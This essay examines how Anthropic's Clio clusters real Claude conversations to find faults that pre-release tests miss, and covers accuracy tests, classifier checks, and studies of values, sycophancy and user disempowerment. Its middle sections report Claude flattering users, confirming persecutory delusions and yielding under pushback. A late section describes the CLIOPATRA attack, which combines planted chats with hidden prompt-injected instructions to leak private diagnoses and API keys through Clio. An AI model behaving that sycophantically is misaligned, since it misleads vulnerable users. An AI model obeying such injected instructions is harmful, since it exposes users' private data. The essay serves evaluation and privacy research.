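The names become less accurate at higher levels. Claude put the Jailbreak cluster under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", and put that category under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", although the player had asked about neither business nor media content. Claude must assign every cluster to a category, even when none fits well, and the category then needs a name broad enough to cover its contents. Another top-level category in the same run, "Explain concepts and solve problems across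 diverse fields", includes both a question about metaphysics and one about reducing the load on a graphics processor, so an analyst who reads only the top level would learn almost nothing about either.

Finally, analysts see the clusters as a tree, which they can open level by level, or as dots on a map. To draw the map, Clio uses an algorithm called UMAP to reduce the 768 coordinates to two. This distorts some distances but doesn't change which conversations are grouped together. Analysts can zoom in, check how a cluster has grown, or colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused a request.

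### The question decides what the clusters can show

Suppose a model flatters its users in 5% of 100,000 conversations, equally across all subjects, and Clio groups these conversations by the user's task into 1,000 clusters of 100. Each cluster then contains about five flattering conversations, and two or three of them will be among the 50 summaries given to the model that names the cluster. Those summaries describe what the user wanted, such as comments on a poem, and may not mention the reply at all. The analyst sees accurately named clusters about poems, business plans and essays, but no sign of the flattery.

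Now suppose that the question is how the assistant responded to the user's work or ideas. The summaries of the flattering conversations might read "praised the work highly and mentioned no weaknesses". These would lie close together, and there would be 5,000 of them, enough to fill 50 clusters. The conversations and the algorithm are the same, but the fault is now hard to miss. (The question should also tell the model to leave out the subject, or the word "poem" may pull some of the summaries back towards other poems.)

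The same thing can happen when researchers decide what the model reads. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, hid the chatbot's messages from the model that assigned topics, so that the topics would reflect only what people had asked for. This is sensible for studying users, but researchers could not use those topics to find faults in the chatbot's replies. Clio's model reads both sides of the conversation. Its instructions include sample summaries which mention that the assistant refused or needed several attempts, so the summaries may include some facts about the replies even when the model is asked about the user's request.

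Anthropic has asked questions about Claude's replies in real conversations. In a 2025 study that drew on about 4.5 million Claude conversations, it used a separate prompt for pushback. Anthropic still gives "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" as an example of a facet. A low rate of pushback could be a sign of sycophancy.

Clio is meant to reveal faults that nobody has thought of, but an analyst who asks about praise or pushback already has particular faults in mind. Clustering can still show what form a fault takes and when it occurs, but the analyst has to guess roughly where to look. A more general question, such as what was wrong with the assistant's reply, seems to avoid the need for that guess.

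General questions create a different problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if the question requires one. If asked about people's attitude to running, it might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is a stationary activity. If asked for a criticism of the assistant, it will find one however well the assistant behaved. The cluster names can make this worse, because the naming instructions slightly favour clusters that describe harm. According to Anthropic, a reply that merely agrees with the user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

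Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations that have a problem. The "nothing notable" option seems better for finding unknown faults, because someone must define a problem before a classifier can detect it.

Analysts can afford to ask about more than the user's task. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Reading and summarising the conversations costs $45, naming the clusters costs $3.75 and building the hierarchy costs six cents. The estimate assumes short conversations of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a single open-ended question. On the same assumptions, asking ten different questions would cost under $500.

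### What the accuracy tests measured

In the main test, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theology, in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without knowing the topics. The researchers then gave Clio the 20 topics and had it assign each cluster to one. This placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy by language ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

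On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues partly attributed the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which affected both how it wrote the test conversations and how it sorted them. Some of the 18 harmful categories also overlapped. The drop is still a concern for a safety tool, which has to work on unpleasant conversations in particular.

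The 94% accuracy is impressive, but the task was fairly easy. The researchers supplied the broad topics, so Clio didn't have to discover them. A conversation about share prices placed in a cluster about mortgages would count as correct as long as both belonged to financial planning. Each topic also had nearly a thousand conversations, so the test doesn't measure how Clio handles rare ones. Claude also wrote the conversations it later summarised, which probably made them tidier than what real people type.

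Tamkin and colleagues also let Clio build the whole hierarchy by itself and compared the result with the true topics, but they didn't calculate a score. Most categories were sensible, but a large share of the questions about geopolitics ended up in a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

Staff also read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The figure was 93% for the random conversations, which are more like ordinary traffic. With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments across 183 clusters, an average of about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, and nearly all the clusters had accurate names.

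All of these tests are about topics, as Anthropic states in its 2026 appendix. It adds that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the original paper did not validate. The paper therefore gives no accuracy figure for the use that matters most as a check on pre-release evaluations.

Researchers could test how well analysts and Clio together find an unexpected behaviour. They could take 100,000 conversations, replace the replies in a thousand of them with flattering ones, and give the resulting clusters to analysts who don't know what has changed. The analysts would have to choose their questions in advance, as they would in real life. Tamkin and colleagues report no such experiment, and they acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

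### Open-ended clusters and fixed categories

The main alternative to clustering is to write the list of categories first and have a model sort everything into it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues did this for OpenAI in *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025). The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the team asked a model questions about each message, such as whether it was work-related or asked for tutoring. They checked the model's answers against those of human readers.

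Fixed categories can show change over time. In June 2024, messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were split evenly between work and personal use, and a year later nearly three-quarters were personal. These figures can be compared because the definition of work stayed the same. Clusters can't be compared this way, because two runs of Anthropic's system on the same data produce different clusters. If a cluster about relationship advice grows from 2% to 3% of conversations between two runs, people may be asking for relationship advice more often, or the algorithm may have drawn the boundary in a different place.

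Fixed categories can't reveal a use that the list leaves out, because the model will sort it into another category. On ChatGPT, three broad topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) make up nearly 80% of conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tried to see what such categories contain. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, then analyzed the 202,590 conversations using both OpenAI's 24 categories and open-ended clustering.

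The clusters revealed uses that the list had grouped into broader categories. Ways of earning money online made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, and current affairs made up 7% in Nigeria. Religious questions stood out in Nigeria and Pakistan. The translation example is less convincing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that their largest Pakistani cluster, translation between Urdu and English, has no counterpart in OpenAI's list. But their results from that list also show Pakistan leading in translation, so the cluster adds only the pair of languages.

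Even an accurate category can give the wrong impression of the conversations in it. One author read 400 conversations from a category called "Expressing", for messages that share feelings or reflections. Hardly any were purely emotional, and nearly all included a request for information, advice or some task. The author could read them because the donors had agreed to share their chats with researchers. Analysts using Clio would have needed to think of this question to discover the pattern.

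Analysts can use fixed categories or open-ended clusters for any question they ask about the conversations. For example, a fixed list can describe the model's behaviour, and open-ended clusters can describe the user's topic. For measuring prevalence, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, with clusters to show what each category contains. For a fault that nobody expected, the analyst has to start with clusters. Clusters of replies may suggest that the model is flattering people, and the analyst can then define flattery, build a grader for it and run the grader on a fresh sample. Until then, the size of the cluster is only a rough hint of how common the problem is.

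### What is public about Anthropic Insights

Anthropic described the current version in August 2026, when it reported on a trial of the system by outside researchers. The basic method has not changed, and according to the appendix, the prompts are substantially the same as those in the 2024 paper. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. The system then clusters the open-ended answers and counts the multiple-choice and numerical ones, and researchers see only the results. Each of the trial's three studies used about 250,000 conversations, and anyone can download the resulting clusters.

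The appendix also describes the clusters' flaws more openly than the original paper does. One topic can be split across several clusters if Claude describes it in different words. The system merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a cluster may combine unrelated activities. It also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, cover several topics.

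Anthropic's accompanying post, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, adds that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

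Neither document gives the number of clusters, the minimum size of a cluster or the version of Claude that reads the conversations. Neither reports a general accuracy test for questions about the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how often the system would detect a fault like the one in GPT-4o.

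## What analysis of real conversations has found

Without such an accuracy test, the best evidence of what Clio can detect is what Anthropic has found with it. The first published findings, from 2024, are mostly about people misusing Claude. Later studies of Claude's own behavior are more useful for judging whether pre-release evaluations had missed anything.

### Abuse spread across many accounts

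In late September 2024, Anthropic discovered a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines, according to its post announcing Clio. Clio had grouped their conversations into one large cluster, in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. Asking for keywords is ordinary marketing work, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the rules prohibit coordinated abuse. Anthropic therefore investigated the accounts and removed them.

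No pre-release evaluation could have tested for this problem, because no individual reply was bad. A perfect grader reading one conversation at a time would have passed them all. The evidence was the number of accounts doing the same thing, which an analyst can see only by looking at many conversations together.

Clio also grouped conversations from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but doesn't usually ban people for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In another case, heavy traffic from several accounts looked suspicious, and staff found that the account holders were reselling access to Claude without permission.

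Several of these operations used formats that software searching for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped them because it compares meanings. A few authorised staff then read the conversations in suspicious clusters, and Anthropic took no automatic action against anyone based on a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic removed or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the clusters were as leads.

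### A product launch and an election

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected problems but didn't know what they would be. In October 2024 it released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Staff had mapped the risks and red-teamed the model, but they doubted they had thought of everything. After the launch, Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them.

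Anthropic's Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safety measures, better understand the possible harms and act against some accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues do not name any harm that the earlier tests had missed. Anthropic may have found one and chosen not to publish it, or it may have found only kinds of misuse that it already knew about. Monitoring a launch this way is sensible, but this case isn't evidence that Clio caught something red-teaming had missed.

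In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to cluster conversations that Claude had labelled as political. It was worried about misleading content, disinformation aimed at particular groups, impersonation of candidates or officials, and harms it had not foreseen. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain the American political system or to help with academic data analysis. Others looked suspicious, so Anthropic investigated them with further Clio runs and limited manual reading, then removed some accounts.

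Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its rules already banned this, so here too the published result is a known offence, found in a search for unknown ones. The absence of anything worse is mildly reassuring, but Clio might have missed a careful disinformation campaign. (Anthropic has since analysed conversations about the 2026 midterms, which a later section discusses.)

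### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic runs automatic classifiers that flag or block harmful conversations. These make mistakes, so Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, with 5 for those most likely to be harmful. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

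Concern scores and flag rates had a correlation of r = 0.71 across clusters, so differences in concern score account for about half of the variation in flag rates (r² ≈ 0.5). This suggests that both measures track something similar, but they still differ on many clusters. A cluster with a high concern score and few flags may contain harmful conversations that the classifiers miss, while one with many flags and a low concern score probably contains false alarms.

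The classifiers wrongly flagged some chats in which people asked for help with their own résumés. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details made these chats look like attempts to track or target someone. Other false alarms included questions about profile pictures, questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and programming questions that touched on security.

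The classifiers missed some content, including sexually explicit material that users had asked Claude to translate. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, and Claude may have refused harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

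These results depend on the concern score, which Tamkin and colleagues treated as the truth for this purpose. They had compared it with human ratings of the 200 conversations used to check Clio's summaries and found a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that Claude and the humans put the conversations in the same order. But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged half of that sample, and ranking a sample with so many bad conversations is easier than picking out the few bad ones in ordinary traffic.

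The comparison also can't reveal anything that both methods miss. The spam network's conversations, for example, looked innocent individually, so they would probably have received low concern scores and few flags.

Still, a developer can use these findings directly. Anthropic, for example, could add résumés and translated pornography to the test set for its next classifier and see whether the errors go away. Tamkin and colleagues say such patterns can help improve the classifiers, but they don't report error rates from before and after a correction.

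### What the safety cases leave open

These cases have a serious weakness as evidence for checking pre-release evaluations, because most of them concern the users' conduct rather than Claude's. Claude did nothing wrong when it supplied the spammers with keywords. A team looking for usage policy violations would have little reason to open a cluster of people asking for comments on their poems, even if Claude was flattering all of them.

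Anthropic also relaxed Clio's privacy protections for its safety work. It switched off the aggregation thresholds, which normally hide clusters with too few users or conversations, and the audit in which a model removes clusters containing private information. A small number of authorised staff had access to the results and could trace them to individual accounts. The safety investigations also covered some traffic from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' programs use Claude.

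The spam and role-play clusters would probably have passed the normal thresholds, because each involved many accounts. The resellers might not have, because they had only "several" accounts between them. In each case, Anthropic needed the link to accounts to confirm its suspicions and ban anyone. The later studies of Claude's own conduct are therefore a better guide to what an analyst can find with the protections on, since their researchers worked from aggregated results.

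### Values that nobody listed in advance

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the most open-ended of these studies, examined what values Claude expresses. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and excluded the mainly factual ones, leaving 308,210. Claude read each conversation and wrote short labels for the values in its replies. The study defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to guide the reply, and made no claim about what the model believes. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

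The researchers gave Claude no list of values to choose from, and it produced 3,307 different labels. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. The most common values were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%. Others, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, were specific to particular situations.

Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. Claude supported those values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. The classifier found no clear values to respond to in more than a third of conversations. In the rest, Claude supported users' values about 66% of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content. On the whole, the results confirmed that Anthropic's training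 of Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless had worked as intended.

A few replies expressed unexpected values, such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". These labels were among the rarest, and most appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or some 30 each. The conversations involved particular kinds of task and looked like possible jailbreaks, in which a user gets round the model's safety training. The researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams.

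Finding anything at that frequency is impressive. Short labels probably helped, because a strange label that occurs 30 times remains a separate entry in a list, whereas k-means might have absorbed 30 strange conversations into a larger cluster. But the analysis found likely cases of a known problem, jailbreaks, which red-teamers already spend much of their time looking for. Huang and colleagues don't report what the safety teams concluded or whether a new test followed. They did publish the list of values and their frequencies, which other researchers could use to build tests. Many existing tests of a model's values borrow questionnaires designed for people, and it isn't clear what a chatbot's extraversion score would mean.

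The study also found possible sycophancy but could not measure it. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of conversations. Huang and colleagues note that this could be a suitable response to the user or a form of sycophancy, and leave the question for further research. Their labels can't distinguish the two. If a user and Claude both express authenticity as a value, Claude's reply may be frank or may simply repeat what the user wants to hear. Claude also judged its own conversations, and the researchers warn that it may be too ready to see helpfulness in them, so some flattery could have been labeled as helpfulness.

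### When users hand over their judgement

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), began by defining three forms of disempowerment, in which people come to hold false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or act against their own values. It then looked for conversations that could lead to these outcomes. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or does afterwards, the study mostly measured the potential for harm, rating each form on a scale from none to severe. For false beliefs, validating a questionable belief counted as moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

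The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model first screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and chats where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the severe rate for moral judgements at about 1 in 2,100 and for actions at about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind.

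Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. A test set with plenty of coding and little personal advice would therefore have given a low overall rate, even with careful scoring.

The exact numbers are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates. The screening step missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. In over 95% of the validation cases, the model's rating fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all conversations except those that humans rated severe.

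The researchers then grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs into 132 clusters to see what they had in common. Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought more often than it invented facts, which was rare. In one cluster, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. They cited ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The beliefs became more elaborate over exchanges of 30, 50 or more turns.

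Other clusters described people who let Claude write their romantic messages, including emojis and advice on when to send them. Some sent the messages and later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

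Pre-release evaluations had covered part of this. Anthropic was already measuring sycophancy, and it describes some of these conversations as the most extreme cases of it. But Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over a longer period. A test with one message and one reply can't reproduce a delusion that grows over fifty turns. Scripting is even harder to catch, because drafting a message is what a helpful assistant is supposed to do. Each reply would probably score well on an ordinary helpfulness test, and the problem appears only when someone hands over every decision in a relationship.

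The analysts had defined the categories in advance, so the clusters mainly showed what forms the behaviour took. One scale was for users who treat Claude as an authority, and some of them did address it as "Master". But the grader also selected many conversations in which users made Claude call *them* master. By reading the cluster descriptions, the researchers discovered that the grader had confused the two, and that their definitions had left out a kind of relationship. If they had only counted ratings, they would have recorded the users whom Claude called master as submissive.

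Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. As with the GPT-4o update, a developer that judged Claude by its ratings would have counted some of its most harmful conversations as successes.

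The share of troubled conversations among those that users rated also seemed to rise over time, sharply so around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models. Their caution is justified, because the rise continued over several months instead of happening all at once with a release. It also occurred within the high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. But different people may have begun to send ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models improve, people may also send fewer complaints about plain errors, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated.

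An offline evaluation does better than real traffic here because a developer can give the same prompts to the old model and the new one, which rules out a change in users as the cause of any difference. Traffic can reveal that a problem is growing, but a controlled comparison is usually needed to find out whether the model is responsible.

Sharma and colleagues ran one controlled experiment on part of the training process. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and is used to reward the chatbot for them. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model to pick the best reply from increasingly large subsets. If the preference model gave disempowering replies lower scores, they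 should have been picked less often as the subsets grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction. The grader used to identify disempowering replies sometimes treated very similar replies differently, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but this preference model evidently offered little protection against them.

The paper reports no change to a released model. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other developers could use them. They also called for new benchmarks, written with psychologists and therapists, for users who are vulnerable or in crisis.

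### From a weakness in advice to a changed model

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026) provides the closest link between real conversations and a change in training. The researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found that in 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, people were asking what they should do in their own lives. Another grader checked Claude's responses for sycophancy, looking at whether Claude was willing to push back, keep its position under pressure and give only deserved praise.

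Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Sycophantic relationship advice makes up about 0.18% of all traffic (0.06 × 0.12 × 0.25), so it would barely affect an average over everything people ask Claude.

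The analysts showed where sycophancy was concentrated. Anthropic was already measuring sycophancy in its models, and the analysts had defined it before they began. Anthropic gives no pre-release scores for relationship advice, so it is unclear whether its tests lacked such conversations or included them, with the high rate hidden in an average.

Anthropic's explanation for that rate is only partly convincing. Anthropic notes that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but only 9% of those without. If those two rates applied to relationship advice, the expected total would be 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%, or about 11%, but the actual figure was 25%. Either pushback has a much stronger effect when people talk about relationships, or something else about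 these conversations makes Claude agree. An obvious candidate, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one person's account.

Anthropic then used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified ways people pressed Claude to agree, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships that used these kinds of pressure. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour.

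To test the result, Anthropic used real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reports that the study drew on 100,000 feedback conversations in addition to the main sample. The new model, Opus 4.7, had to continue each conversation from partway through as though it had written the earlier replies, a form of the replay method described in a later section. In relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas of guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the messages were fine but pointed to the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier.

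The test is hard because a model that appears to have flattered someone for ten turns tends to continue. But it also favours the new model, because Anthropic chose conversations in which older models were known to have failed, and the new model may fail in different ones. Grading a fresh random sample of traffic in the same way would show whether the 25% figure had fallen. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. To find out, it would have to train two versions that differed only in those data.

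The researchers also found a need that their sycophancy measure didn't address. People asked Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt, and some said they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Claude's usual advice to consult one is of little use to them. Anthropic now plans evaluations for high-stakes questions in law, parenting, health and finance.

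## How users' identities are protected, and how well

Anthropic's studies of personal guidance and disempowerment drew on conversations about failing marriages, medication and delusions. The analysts worked mainly from clusters, but a model wrote each cluster's description from real people's conversations, and Anthropic has published many of these descriptions. The risk that a description exposes someone depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to extract private information. Anthropic's tests and an outside audit found no exposed users, but researchers who attacked a copy of Clio extracted the illnesses of invented patients.

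### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify a person or a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Suppose a 52-year-old teacher in such a village tells Claude she has multiple sclerosis and asks how to break the news to her headteacher. Clio could stop this information from reaching an analyst at any of four points.

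First, a model summarises her conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. A good summary would be "the user wants advice on telling an employer about a diagnosis". The model doesn't always follow these instructions. The Roblox summary, for example, kept the name of the game.

Clio then applies an aggregation threshold, discarding any cluster that doesn't contain enough conversations from enough different accounts. If the teacher's summary kept an identifying detail but fell in a very small cluster, no analyst would see it. Clio has to count accounts as well as conversations because one person may have fifty conversations about the same illness.

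The model that then names and describes the cluster is also instructed to omit private information. It works from 50 of the cluster's summaries, so even if one mentions the teacher's village, the cluster's description normally won't.

Finally, another model reads the finished description and rates its privacy from 1, for text with direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for text with only general details. Clio removes any cluster rated 1 or 2. This sometimes removes too much, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that analysts may lose clusters about public figures or well-known organisations.

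Users get all four layers of protection only when Anthropic uses the system for research, because its safety investigations omit the threshold and the final check.

### The audit of 5,000 conversations

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and rated the privacy of the text at each stage from 1 (least private) to 5 (most private). The share rated 1 or 2 fell as the text passed through the layers, and none of the clusters that analysts would have seen contained private data.

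The Clio paper describes the remaining error rate as undetectable, which is a modest claim. If the 5,000 audited conversations formed 100 clusters, a system that exposed somebody in 3% of its clusters would still have had about a 5% chance of passing the audit without a single leak. With clusters of the same size, a run on 250,000 conversations would produce 5,000 clusters, and that system would expose somebody in about 150 of them. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* goes further than the paper, stating that testing has validated that Clio's research outputs "contain no identifiable private information".

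The argument for several layers is that a private detail must get past all of them to leak. If three models each missed one leak in ten, and did so independently, only one leak in a thousand would get through. But Clio's three models belong to the same family and follow similar instructions, so if one mistakes a private detail for harmless, the others may too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated failures. They also mention that a cluster could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying any member, a harm that no search for names would catch.

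Tamkin and colleagues claim no formal privacy guarantee for Clio because its output is free text. The established standard of k-anonymity requires each person in a released table to share their listed attributes with at least k − 1 others. Anyone can check this for columns such as age and postcode, but free text has no fixed columns, and a single unusual phrase may identify someone. Differential privacy, a stronger standard explained below, is similarly hard to apply to descriptions that a model writes freely. Tamkin and colleagues therefore rely on testing, so the strength of their evidence depends on the quality of the tests.

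### Leaks through quotation

The simplest way for a description to expose someone is to quote them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens when nothing prevents it. Mehta generated 3,000 short artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" in about 60% of them, using traceable strings such as invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases. A program grouped the conversations with k-means and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared word for word in the descriptions of 50 (96%) of the 52 clusters that contained any.

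The risk to an individual user was much lower, even though nearly every description exposed somebody. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted very few conversations.

Mehta then changed the program to withhold clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and delete any text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a US postal code or a canary. Leakage fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

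Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but the deletion evidently provided most of the protection. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries. Only two of the clusters with canaries had been free of leaks before, so if the program formed the same clusters both times, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked with only the minimum-size threshold, which doesn't stop a description from quoting someone.

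The canaries were also easy to delete because the program could search for a known format. It would not have removed "a 52-year-old teacher with multiple sclerosis", and Mehta warns that such programs miss identifying descriptions.

Clio's models paraphrase instead of quoting and are told to leave out names. CanaryBench did not test Clio, but it shows how much users' privacy depends on those models following their instructions.

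### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to make the models break those instructions. The paper was first released in March 2026 and is to appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers imagined an attacker who wants to learn what illness a particular person has. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker can use the chatbot like anyone else and read the published cluster descriptions, but has no access to the company's computers.

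The attack combines two known techniques, data poisoning and prompt injection. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data that a system will analyse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process. Here, the attacker plants chats that resemble what the target probably asked, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster as the target's chat. Hidden instructions in the planted chats then lead Clio's models to include the target's diagnosis in the cluster's description.

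This attack also defeats the aggregation threshold, which is meant to hide each person among strangers, because the attacker's planted chats take the strangers' place. If the planted chats fall just short of the minimum cluster size, the cluster appears only when another conversation has joined it, so its appearance is a sign that the attack has worked.

For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, which they built from its published prompts. In each main trial, they mixed 1,000 real WildChat conversations with one artificial medical chat and the attacker's planted chats. They repeated this for 100 artificial patients, running the copy on each of four model families.

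The attacker did best when the copy ran on Qwen, a family of openly available models. When allowed to stay silent if unsure, the attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 patients and was wrong about only one. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that the attack extracts the medical history from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the prompts, the attacker answered for only 17 patients but was right every time. A model guessing from the public facts alone would have been right about four of those 17.

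An attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one got answers for 26 patients from the Claude version. Annamalai and colleagues also hid API keys, the secret codes that let programs use a service, in artificial coding requests that asked for the key to appear unchanged. They recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. In the other 44, the attack failed because Clio's first summary, which is its first layer of protection, left the key out.

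Annamalai and colleagues left the fourth layer, the final privacy check, out of their main experiments and tested it separately on 163 clusters whose descriptions had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top rating of 5. Using a more powerful model as the checker made no difference.

The checker noted that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common demographic details, and that the medical conditions were generic. These observations are reasonable, but the danger comes from what the attacker already knows. The flatmate of an 18-year-old man with a stiff neck and meningitis may recognise him from a description that wouldn't identify him to a stranger. The checker also can't detect that most of the cluster is fake, because it receives only the description.

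Annamalai and colleagues count a disease as private information even when no name is attached. One could object that Clio's prompts mainly list identifiers such as names and addresses, but the researchers reply that Clio's paper makes a much broader promise. Anthropic's more recent threat model, from 2026, supports them. It sets out the risks that the company's research releases must withstand. These include someone learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, even when the data never states it directly.

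### Would it work on the real system?

The attack becomes much harder as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got an answer for 26% of patients when Clio analysed 1,000 WildChat conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's recent studies have started from samples of 250,000 to 1.5 million. But any successful extraction is a serious failure for the person concerned, and even with 100,000 conversations the attacker's answers were all correct.

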